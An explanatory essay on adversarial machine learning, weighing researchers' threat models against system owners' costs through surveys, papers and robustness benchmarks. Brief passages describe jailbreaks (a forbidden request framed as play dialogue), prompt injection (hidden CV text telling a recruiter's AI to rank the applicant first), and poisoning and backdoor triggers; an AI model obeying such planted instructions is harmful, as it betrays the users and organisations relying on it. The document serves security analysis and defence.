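# Why threat models in machine-learning security clash with what system owners want, and how that slows defence

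## What a threat model is and what a system owner wants

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program, called a model, learns its rules from examples. Companies use models to filter email, recognise faces, stop fraudulent payments, steer cars and answer questions in chat. Some people profit when a model gets things wrong, such as a spammer who wants an advertisement to get past the filter or a thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learning systems and of defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

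Work in machine-learning security usually begins with a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. The system owner is the organisation that runs the system, pays for it and decides which defences it gets. It cares first about accuracy, running cost, speed, few false alarms and satisfied users. If a defence does well by the researcher's measure but would cost the owner more than the attacks it stops, the owner leaves it out.

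### Goal, knowledge, capability, strategy

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by academics and industry researchers, breaks a threat model into four elements. One is the attacker's goal, which security engineers classify by the property under attack: integrity if the attacker wants a wrong answer, availability if the attacker wants the system too slow or unreliable to use, and confidentiality if the attacker wants the training data or the model itself. Another is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack against it.

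Capability covers what the attacker can change or do, such as editing an input, slipping examples into the training data, or sending ten queries or a million. Strategy is how the attacker uses their knowledge and capability to reach their goal. An attacker with white-box knowledge can compute a gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each number in the input to push the model towards an error. A spammer without that knowledge may send twenty versions of a message and keep one that gets past the filter. This spammer's goal might be to get an advertisement into inboxes, their knowledge might be limited to what a free account at the same provider shows, their capability might be rewriting the message at will, and their strategy might be trying wordings until one gets through.

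Apruzzese and colleagues have a reservation about this scheme because it describes the attacker's relation to the model, which is only one component of a larger system. Other software runs before the model, and other rules or people often come after it. In network intrusion detection, for example, traffic that matches a known signature typically never reaches a model.

The main types of attack target different parts of a machine-learning system. Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong, for example by spelling a telltale word in a spam email with a zero. Poisoning corrupts the training data. Spammers might use a group of accounts to repeatedly mark their own junk as "not spam", so that the next version of the filter learns from those marks. A backdoor makes a model misread inputs that contain a trigger while handling everything else normally. An attacker can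 create one by planting training pictures that all carry the same sticker, which then becomes the trigger. In model stealing, a rival might send photographs to a paid labelling service and train a copy of its model on the answers. Membership inference determines only whether a particular record was in the training data, but for a clinic's model that may be enough to reveal that a neighbour was a patient. An energy-latency attack feeds a model inputs that take unusually long to process, which can slow down a shop's image search for every customer.

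Language models brought two more kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should block. For example, a user might present a forbidden request as dialogue for a play. Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. A job applicant could hide white text in a CV instructing the recruiter's AI assistant to rank them first. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy for comment on 9 November. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which act through tools as well as answering. It still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and has no dimension for what the owner gives up by adopting a defence.

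### Epsilon, and what 8/255 means

For pictures, researchers have settled on a standard version of the evasion game. To a model, a picture is a list of numbers, $x$, with a right label, $y$. The attacker may add a second list of the same length, $\delta$ (delta), and wins if the model mislabels $x+\delta$. One rule limits the attacker:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the largest entry in $\delta$, ignoring signs, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is a fixed upper limit on it.

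Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture by up to eight steps in either direction, choosing each change separately. A red value of 120, for example, could become anything from 112 to 128. Eight steps is about 3% of the full range, and on most pictures a viewer would have to look hard to see the change.

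Such small steps do harm because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this using a linear model, which multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$, up or down to match the sign of its weight, moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 moves the total as far as changing 96 inputs of average weight from zero to full brightness.

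*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public league table of defended image models, sets the budget at 8/255 for the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger ones in ImageNet. It assumes a white-box attacker. Its score, robust accuracy, is the share of pictures a model labels correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can check every change, so the league table reports the share that survives a fixed set of four attacks, which may overstate the model's robust accuracy. The small budget is practical because the right label should stay the same under any allowed change, so a computer can mark the test without asking a person what the altered picture shows.

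### Two objectives

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the researcher's aim as a single expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer to the altered input $x+\delta$ gets further from the right label $y$. The parameters $\theta$ (theta) are the numbers that training adjusts. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes open to the attacker, here every $\delta$ within the budget. The attack is the inner step, "max", which picks the change that raises the loss most. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the resulting loss over examples $(x,y)$ from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of ordinary data. Training is the outer step, "min", which finds the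 parameters that make this average as low as possible. If the loss gets close to zero, no allowed change makes the model answer wrongly. This is a much stronger assurance than surviving a list of known attacks, but training for it takes more computation and loses some accuracy on ordinary data.

An owner's aim looks different on paper. For a filter that passes or blocks each input, it comes to roughly this:

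$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \pi\,c_M\,m(\theta) \;+\; (1-\pi)\,c_F\,f(\theta) \;+\; r(\theta) \qquad \text{subject to } t(\theta)\le T$$

Now $\theta$ stands for the choice of system, including any defences around the model. The share of inputs that are malicious is $\pi$. The filter misses a fraction $m(\theta)$ of them, and each miss costs $c_M$. The other $1-\pi$ of inputs are harmless. The filter blocks a fraction $f(\theta)$ of these, its false positive rate, at a cost of $c_F$ each. Running the system on one input costs $r(\theta)$. The sum is the expected cost per input. A decision takes time $t(\theta)$, and $T$ is the longest wait the owner will accept. A card payment, for example, has to clear while the customer is at the till.

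The researcher's formula has no term for $\pi$ because it assumes an attacker is present for every input. This omission can change which model is preferable. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reproduce a comparison in which one robustly trained image model is preferable to an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. An owner who estimates that attackers are present one time in a thousand would reject the robust model even if they accepted all the robustness results. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) give the general rule that organisations apply a defence only if it costs less than the attack's financial damage multiplied by its probability.

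The owner's version also has a weakness, because both $\pi$ and $m(\theta)$ change as attackers adapt to a new filter that hurts them. A miss rate measured on last month's spam is a poor guide to how often this month's filter will miss spam from someone who has had a week to adapt to it. Researchers who assume the worst case don't have to guess these values, which is a good part of that assumption's appeal.

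### A million messages a day

Suppose a mail service handles a million messages a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious and 999,000 are harmless. A filter that wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless messages still blocks 9,990 of them a day. Even if it catches every malicious message, about ten of every eleven messages it blocks are harmless.

Perfect detection prevents $1{,}000\,c_M$ of harm and causes $9{,}990\,c_F$, so the filter is worth using only where a miss is at least about ten times as harmful as a wrongly blocked message. For ordinary spam, a wrongly blocked message is the more harmful error. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, call false positives the "critical and dominant cost" of spam filtering, because one stray advertisement hardly matters and a lost message can be a disaster. They set the penalty for letting a spam message through at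 1 and tried penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 for blocking a good one. For the mail service above, catching all thousand bad messages a day would justify losing about 100 good ones at a penalty of 10, but only one at a penalty of 1,000.

This does not always hold. If a miss means an emptied bank account, the owner may accept many false alarms. Flagged messages can also go to a second check instead of being discarded, which lowers $c_F$ but takes staff or computing time. But the rarer the attack, the less the calculation favours any filter. An owner cannot do the calculation from a paper that gives only an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal.

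### How the costs dropped out

Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which both sides have gains and losses. The filter gains or loses with each decision and loses a little for each feature of a message it measures. The spammer gains from each delivery and loses from each alteration, and so leaves a message alone when disguising it would lose more than delivery would gain. They tested this on a mailing-list archive with 2,412 good messages and 481 spam. With the penalty for a false positive at 10, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 good ones. When a simulated spammer added up to 20 innocent words per message, the same filter missed all 481. A filter built to expect that spammer missed 93 and blocked no good mail, in under five milliseconds per message. Raising the penalty to 1,000 made this filter more cautious about blocking mail, and its misses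 rose to 164. The experiment assumes that each side knows the other's gains and losses and that the spammer knows the filter exactly, which the paper concedes is unlikely in practice.

Some researchers kept to this approach. Dritsoula (2017), for instance, analyses a game in which the defender weighs correct detection against the losses from false alarms. Most of the field grew out of different work. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, and named the altered pictures adversarial examples. They were interested in how networks generalise, and their search did not account for an attacker's expenses or an owner's losses. The epsilon budget followed a year later. Gilmer and colleagues,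 including Goodfellow, later described it as a toy problem that was easy to score, and said Goodfellow and his colleagues had hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. The easily scored problem proved popular, and in 2020 Croce and colleagues put the literature on adversarial examples at more than 3,000 papers.

Gilmer and colleagues found much the same rules in well over fifty defence papers. They looked for real products or services whose attackers need to make changes that nobody can see, and found no compelling example. Someone who pirates a pay-per-view boxing match crops the picture or films a television screen, and the viewers do not mind. A spammer composes an image from scratch. A person who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the defence that Mądry and colleagues had built for handwritten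 digits, which was still unbroken against changes within the size limit it was designed for. They drew randomly placed lines across the digits and, half the time, found an error in six tries or fewer.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point in the same paper. They held that a defence which raises the ordinary error rate makes a system less secure, because an attacker can send unaltered inputs until the system gets one wrong. He replied that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. He also defended work on small changes to inputs as basic research. That argument seems fair, but the objection still applies to papers that claim to protect deployed systems. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient".

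### Owners, users and everyone else

The owner's formula counts the owner's losses, but other people bear part of the harm. Users deal with the system day to day. Apruzzese and colleagues separate the administrators who configure it from the employees or customers who may not know that a model is acting on them. Affected third parties neither run nor use the system, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car or a person whose intimate photograph someone else uploads past a site's filter.

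Users are not always on the owner's side. The boxing fans, for example, collude with the pirate. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim, so a defence that treats every user as a suspect will annoy the victims in order to stop the attackers.

Harm to users and third parties counts towards $c_M$ and $c_F$ only as far as it affects the owner. If a mail filter blocks a job offer, the applicant may lose a career while the mail provider receives one complaint. An injured pedestrian counts only through a lawsuit, a recall or bad press. A defence can therefore be worth having for everyone combined but not for the owner. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because they consider it too dependent on the application, so the owner sets the level where no law does.

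## What companies say about defending their models, and what research papers assume

Pre-2025 studies of practitioners consistently found that few companies had any defence against attacks on their models. Some of the people interviewed had weighed the danger and ranked it below others. Many had never heard of it or had misunderstood it, and could not have said whether a defence was worthwhile. Research papers were not much help, since they often covered models and attackers unlike those the practitioners had to deal with.

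### Twenty-eight organisations in 2020

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft. At each they spoke to a developer who built models and to whoever was responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen had more than 1,000 staff, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as banking, health care and cybersecurity, so they should have been among the most likely to be defending their models in 2020.

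All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, all of them large companies or government bodies. One security analyst named "spearphishing and malware on the box" as the top threat and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Spearphishing is fraudulent email tailored to one victim. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. The paper's introduction puts the figure at 25 of 28, apparently counting three government bodies that had not properly answered.

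Kumar and colleagues also asked organisations which single attack would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and only two chose adversarial examples. Poisoning may have come first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. A financial firm that recommends products to its customers mentioned Tay unprompted.

Several respondents assumed that somebody else had dealt with the problem. Security analysts expected the free software libraries from Google and Facebook to be hardened against attack already, and a company that rented its models expected the provider to supply robust ones. A machine-learning engineer didn't expect any system to be immune, but wanted roughly the information an owner needs to judge what a defence is worth: how well the system would perform under attack, how it might fail and what the worst outcome would be.

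The sample had no start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It was skewed towards organisations whose work centres on security, so a broader sample would probably have shown less readiness.

Surveys over the next two years, several of which Apruzzese and colleagues list, had similar results. Boenisch and colleagues titled their 2021 study with a developer's admission, "I never thought about securing my machine learning systems". Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the mobile apps they studied that contained a model left it unprotected. In 2020 the research firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022 almost a third of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. But at the end of 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues still found little evidence of adversarial examples outside research, and practitioners' views had barely changed.

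### Why twenty of twenty-one had no defence

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated the reasons in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They hired 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and interviewed each for about 80 minutes. The advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it, and the interviewers let participants describe their projects before raising the subject. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and twenty of the 21 had never put a defence against it in place.

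Participants had little reason to learn about attacks on models. They learned what they needed for a project, a compliance course or a degree, and these rarely covered such attacks. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Clients could require a certificate in data security, but Mink and colleagues knew of no equivalent for adversarial machine learning. Some participants had come across the subject by chance in podcasts or blogs, which tended to describe attacks but not defences. Three had encountered it at university and could each name a threat, but none could describe a defence. The exception was a data scientist at a defence contractor who saw such attacks "all the time" and had to persuade the firm's own data suppliers that they were real.

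They also had no means of assessing the risk. Only one of the 21 participants had tested a model against deliberate attack before release, and none monitored a running model for attacks. They measured accuracy on ordinary data, which does not show how a model behaves when someone picks the inputs to fool it. One participant promised colleagues a treat if they could break a new model, which may well turn up odd failures but probably not the ones an attacker would find by systematic search. Another waited for clients to report errors. Complaints might expose a poisoning attack that ruins accuracy for everyone, but a handful of well-chosen evasions could pass unnoticed. A manager at a bank whose clients could query its models felt protected because the company had a security team. Mink and colleagues point out that general security measures do not protect the model itself, and that without such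 protection a dishonest client could still extract private data through those queries.

Responsibility for the problem was unclear because the work was divided among teams. A poisoned record enters during data collection, the defence belongs there or in training, and the damage appears once the model is in use. In several of the companies, different teams handled these stages and knew little about each other's work. One data scientist trained models on whatever data the client sent and could not say whether anyone had checked it. The bank manager had never worked on a project with the security team. Asked whose job it would be to protect a model, participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. Only one participant knew of a team with that task.

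Where people did consider a defence, they had to weigh it against deadlines, budgets and accuracy. One engineer said that projects were so compressed that there was "no time nor energy" for it. The data scientist at the defence contractor thought adequate protection would take three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. An analyst in government finance said that a bank loses money when its model loses accuracy, so the security staff, not the modellers, would have to adapt. The first engineer, without giving figures, thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the whole project would otherwise collapse.

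No participant knew of a ready-made tool either. Several said they would look first in the programming libraries or cloud services they already used. Free toolkits for testing models against attack did exist, and Kumar and colleagues had named three in 2020. These toolkits had apparently not reached the participants, or not in a form they could use.

Mink and colleagues did not try to measure how common each obstacle is. They stopped interviewing when no new themes came up, and they warn that freelancers on one platform, all aged between 23 and 37, may not resemble the profession. Interviews of this kind can show that an obstacle exists and how it leads to an undefended model, but not how many companies it affects. People also tend to overstate their diligence, so actual practice may be worse than the interviews suggest.

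### What outsiders can reach

Grosse and colleagues put 43 questions to 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. They asked what third parties, meaning anyone outside the company and its clients, could access. Of the respondents, 6.6% said third parties could access their training data, and 71.6% said nobody could. Third parties could send queries to the model at 39.5% of respondents' companies, while 48.1% let nobody do so. Model outputs were freely visible for 49.1% and hidden for 37%. The model's internals were public for 7.7% and closed for 75.5%. The remaining respondents allowed access only within the company and its clients, or did not answer.

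The table shows the share of respondents whose systems gave outsiders the access each type of attack requires. An attack usually needs several kinds of access together. The most common combination, at 32.8%, was open inputs and outputs with everything else closed. Another 25.1% opened nothing.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
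| Backdoor | Training data, and inputs to set off the trigger | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Inputs and the model's internals | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Property inference (learning general facts about the training data) | The model's internals | 4.8% |

Outsiders could carry out white-box evasion, the attack used to rank image models on the standard leaderboard, at about one company in 25, and black-box evasion at about one in three. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all the attacks they examined could happen in practice, but that research often assumes too much in the attacker's favour.

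The low figure for poisoning needs qualifying, because an attacker can tamper with data before the company collects it. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from them. Nearly half of all respondents (48.1%) also adapted other people's models, which could already contain a backdoor. The amount of data an attacker can alter matters too. Of the 16 poisoning papers in a survey that Grosse and colleagues drew on, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Few companies in Grosse and colleagues' sample took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. They tended to take a great deal or little to none.

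Black-box attacks work by repeatedly querying a model. Of the 11 black-box evasion attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 24% of respondents had systems that allowed at least 1,000 queries, and about 29% had systems that allowed at least 100. Most of these systems had no limit at all. The mismatch is therefore smaller than it looks from the 4.8% of respondents whose limit fell between 100 and 1,000. Grosse and colleagues note that a limit is easy to add, so for many owners the easiest defence against these attacks would be a query limit rather than a change to the model.

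Speed requirements also limit the choice of defence. Of the respondents, 35.8% needed their models to answer in real time, and only 11% had no time pressure. A defence that queries the model several times for each decision would be too slow for many of them.

Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, which is what a random sample of 271 would give ($0.98/\sqrt{271}\approx 0.06$). That margin accounts for chance in sampling but not for who chose to answer, and the respondents were volunteers recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups, including one on machine-learning security. About a quarter left at least one of the questions on access blank. Respondents could also report only what they knew. If modelling teams are as cut off from their colleagues as Mink and colleagues found, some will have reported that a system was closed when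 another department had opened it.

### What has changed since

These findings are out of date in one respect, because the largest developers of language models now defend their models. Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and the earlier studies dealt mainly with models that classify or forecast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), adversarial training, which means training a model on examples of attacks, is almost universal among state-of-the-art models, and developers increasingly filter what goes into the model and what comes out. The report adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Many companies that build smaller models, or rent one from someone else, may still not defend them.

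Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed professionals and, separately, students. Many of the participants across the two surveys had ties to Carnegie Mellon University. The professional survey had 12 respondents, some recruited with posters at a conference in March 2023, so some of the answers may be no newer than those Grosse and colleagues collected. Five of the 12 had met a security problem in a machine-learning project, and about two thirds expected security measures to affect accuracy more than speed or general performance. Asked what mattered in deciding on security, they put ethics first, convenience next and money last. By contrast, Mink's interviewees brought up deadlines and budgets when talking about their actual projects. Asking people to rate the importance of ethics in a questionnaire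 may have encouraged them to give answers that sounded respectable.

Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with a background in security worry more about attacks on models, but their data do not support this. The test they name adds up the probabilities of every possible table of answers at least as unlikely as the one observed, whereas their figures are meant to be the probability of that one table. Applied in full to their published tables, the test gives p-values of about 0.07 for an education in security, 0.73 for an education in privacy and 0.80 for years of experience in security, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only one of the seven respondents with an education in security called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five without. With 12 people, a difference in either direction could easily be due to chance.

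The organisational obstacles seem to have persisted more than the ignorance has. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on the staff who are supposed to make AI systems fair and safe, found a lack of organisational support in nearly every study it covered. Companies put people, time and money into building products first. Studies from 2024 and 2025 describe some improvement, with more posts dedicated to this work, though still far fewer than for development. The review is not specifically about security. *Organization Matters* (2025) is more relevant because it studied red teamers, who attack their own organisation's AI system to find its weaknesses. It found that resistance and inertia inside the organisation limited which harms they could identify.

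Responsibility also still falls to whoever takes it on. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), developers who used AI coding assistants described how they managed without formal guidance. Some restricted what the assistant was allowed to do, reviewed its changes one at a time, or asked it about remaining security problems once the program worked. These habits helped, but less experienced developers mostly lacked them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's networks for intruders, about using language models in their work. After participants had listed their own worries, the interviewers presented five risks specific to such models, because security experts might not have them in mind. Mink and colleagues had met the opposite problem, with people who knew the models but not the security.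 Presenting the list also makes the answers harder to compare, since people who have just read about a risk are more likely to express concern about it.

### What the papers assume

Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 72% were about attacks. Just over half (52%) were about evasion, although only two of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 feared adversarial examples most. Most papers (89%) used only deep-learning models, which are built from many-layered neural networks, and 63% used pictures. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, the areas where a security company would meet an attacker every day.

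The practitioners' own work looked different. More than half of the respondents to Grosse and colleagues had models that took fewer than 1,000 numbers as input, less than a third of what even a tiny colour picture contains. Of the 12 professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues, nine had worked with neural networks and ten with decision trees, a simpler method that sorts cases by a series of questions. An owner can't assume that a result about image networks will carry over to a decision tree with 40 inputs.

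Only 20% of the 88 papers included experiments on a real machine-learning system, and 27% did not mention economics. 57% tried to measure a cost of some kind. These papers often counted queries or computing time but left out people's hours and expertise. Defence papers did better at this than attack papers, usually reporting how much a defence slowed a system or reduced its accuracy. Apruzzese and colleagues insist that each paper is sound on its own. A researcher may reasonably study image networks in a laboratory, but if nearly all researchers do, the literature offers little to the owner of a fraud filter.

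An owner who did read these papers would have trouble telling which attacks applied. Some papers use "white-box" for an attacker who knows both the model and its training data. Others use it for an attacker who knows only the model, but one paper calls that attacker "gray-box". Another paper states in a single sentence that its attacker has no access to the target model and has access to it through an API, the interface through which outside programs send requests. This presumably means that the attacker can send queries but not look inside the model, which an owner would need to know to decide whether to worry.

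Research on language models has moved closer to real systems, but defences lag behind attack and measurement studies. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) coded 120 studies of language models offered as cloud services: 52 attacks, 18 measurement studies and 50 defences. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 (64%) included a production service, one that real customers use, compared with 15 of the 50 defences (30%). Most defences had been tried only on models that the researchers ran themselves, so it is unknown whether they would work on the services most companies rent.

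This gap exists partly because a researcher with an account can attack a commercial service but cannot install many of the defences. Those defences change how the provider trains the model or runs its servers, so only the provider can install them. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware schemes for protecting customers from a dishonest provider and found that customers could not adopt any of them without that provider's cooperation.

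The gap in what defences target is harder to excuse. Language-model services charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so an attacker can run up somebody else's bill by provoking very long answers. None of the 50 defences targets this kind of attack. Only five of the 120 studies address availability or cost, even though Zhou and colleagues ran extra searches for them. Three industry threat catalogues include the attack, among them the one from OWASP, a software security foundation, which lists it as "Unbounded Consumption". Owners may already contain the damage with ordinary usage limits, which would leave researchers little to invent, but the gap is still odd given how closely owners watch running costs.

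Some of the defences also fell short of the researchers' own standard, which is to test against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the defence. Of the 20 that protect a model's behaviour, for instance against jailbreaks and prompt injection, five reported a full test of this kind, seven reported a partial one and eight reported none. An owner could therefore come across a defence that nobody had tested on a live service or against such an attacker.

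These percentages describe the chosen corpus, not the whole field. Zhou and colleagues took only a representative sample of the huge literature on model behaviour, and they covered the newest papers less completely. One author coded every paper and a second checked a quarter of them. The two agreed well on most points, and least on whether a defence had been tested against an adaptive attack.

### Low risk, or no way to tell

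Companies may have failed to act because they correctly judged that attacks on their models are unlikely or would do little harm, or because they cannot judge the risk. If the risk is low, researchers should study the attackers that owners actually face. If owners cannot judge the risk, they need tests and monitoring that a non-specialist can run, and a better defence would go unused until they had them.

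Some of the evidence suggests that companies have sound reasons for giving adversarial examples low priority. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that many attacks more common than these already got past detection, and asked "why prioritize this one?" He said the expense for a criminal lies in building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, rather than in computing an adversarial example. Sophos deals with attackers constantly, so his opinion is informed. It also fits what Apruzzese and colleagues saw at another security company, where phishers fooled an image-based detector by cropping and blurring logos. Many systems also have no obvious attacker. Mink's participants forecast sales, predicted a postal service's distribution and classified oil and gas reserves, and it is hard to name an outsider who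 would profit from a wrong answer and could also reach the inputs. The participant who did face attackers regularly, at the defence contractor, took them seriously.

Other evidence suggests that people did not know how their models could be attacked. One engineer in Mink's study worked for a contractor that offered its models to outside users through an API. The engineer had heard of adversarial examples and found them worrying, but believed that such an attack "can only happen on the backend of our company". On this view, an attacker would first have to break into the company's servers, which would be a bigger problem than the attack on the model. This was wrong, because the API already gave outsiders everything a black-box attack requires. The engineer concluded that the matter "shouldn't be very problematic". That may have been right if nobody wanted to attack those models, but the engineer's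 reasoning did not depend on whether anyone did.

Without monitoring, such mistakes are hard to correct. An owner's calculation depends on the share of inputs that are malicious and on how many of those get through. None of Mink's 21 participants was collecting either figure. A year without a known attack might mean that no one tried or that an attempt went unnoticed.

Grosse and colleagues looked for a link between what respondents knew about security and how much access their systems gave to outsiders. If companies set access by weighing the risk, those with more knowledge would be expected to give less. They found no statistically significant relation for knowledge of either general security or AI security. Because they tested 56 combinations, they had to set a very strict threshold for significance, and a modest relation could have missed it. The respondent also may not have been the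 one who decided on access, and a company that sells translations has to accept text from strangers however much it knows about security. At most, the result suggests that where a system was closed, the reason was often the nature of the business and not a judgement about attacks.

Both readings are therefore probably true, but of different companies. For the quarter of respondents who give outsiders no access, giving these attacks low priority looks sensible, though models and data brought in from elsewhere leave some doubt. It may also be sensible for the third who let anyone send inputs and read the answers, but few of them are likely to have had evidence for that. Settling the question would take records from systems whose owners look for attacks. More interviews would not settle it, because people who have never looked for attacks cannot report how many there were.

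## Adversarial training and the price of a robust classifier

Even an owner who knew exactly how often attackers came would still need to know a defence's drawbacks. These are best measured for adversarial training, which follows from the formula of Mądry and colleagues and which most of the leading robust image models still use. It requires extra computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

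### Ten rounds of attack for every picture

In an ordinary training cycle, a program runs the model on a batch of labelled pictures, measures the loss and nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Adversarial training inserts an attack before the nudge. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built the change to each picture $x$ in ten rounds of the following calculation:

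$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{t-1},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The program starts with a random change, $\delta^{0}$, within the budget of 8/255. In each round, it uses the gradient, $\nabla_{\delta}L$, to move every colour value by $\alpha$, here 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss. Then "proj" pulls any value that has left the budget back to the limit. If the random start changes a red value from 120 to 123 and the gradient for that value is always positive, the value rises to 125, then 127, then 128, the upper limit, where it stays.

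After the tenth round, the program trains the model on the altered picture with its original label. The next cycle needs new attacks because training has changed the model's parameters, and the old alterations may no longer fool it. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a loss called TRADES, which balances performance on altered and ordinary pictures.

Each round runs the model forwards and then backwards to get the gradient. With ten rounds, a training cycle takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times for training as a whole.

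Robust models also do better with larger networks and far more pictures, which further increases the computation needed to train them. The training set of CIFAR-10 has 50,000 tiny pictures, sorted into ten kinds. For their best model, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic pictures and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. This raised the record for robust accuracy by about three percentage points. They estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

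Some of this computation can be avoided. Wang and colleagues trained mostly on shrunken images with one round of attack, then briefly on larger images with three rounds. Their largest model still took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best, but they estimate it would have taken about 250 times as much without these shortcuts.

Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, for a different reason. An ordinary model learns any pattern that helps it guess the label, including faint ones that have little to do with the object, such as a regularity in the background that might help tell ships from aeroplanes. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern without exceeding the budget, so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore it. The model then does worse on ordinary pictures where the pattern would have helped. This loss has shrunk over the years but has not gone away,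 and researchers disagree about whether it is inevitable.

### What the leading models score

The table gives the leading scores for three standard image datasets. CIFAR-100 has the same tiny image format as CIFAR-10 but 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet has 1,000. The CIFAR scores come from RobustBench and the ImageNet score from Wang and colleagues. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the accuracies of the best undefended models.

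| Pictures | Budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the robust model | Best undefended model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% | 20.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 71.0% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 7.1 |

Robustness has improved considerably. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 classifies 87.14% of unaltered pictures and 44.04% of attacked ones correctly. An ordinary model that RobustBench lists for comparison gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and none of the attacked ones.

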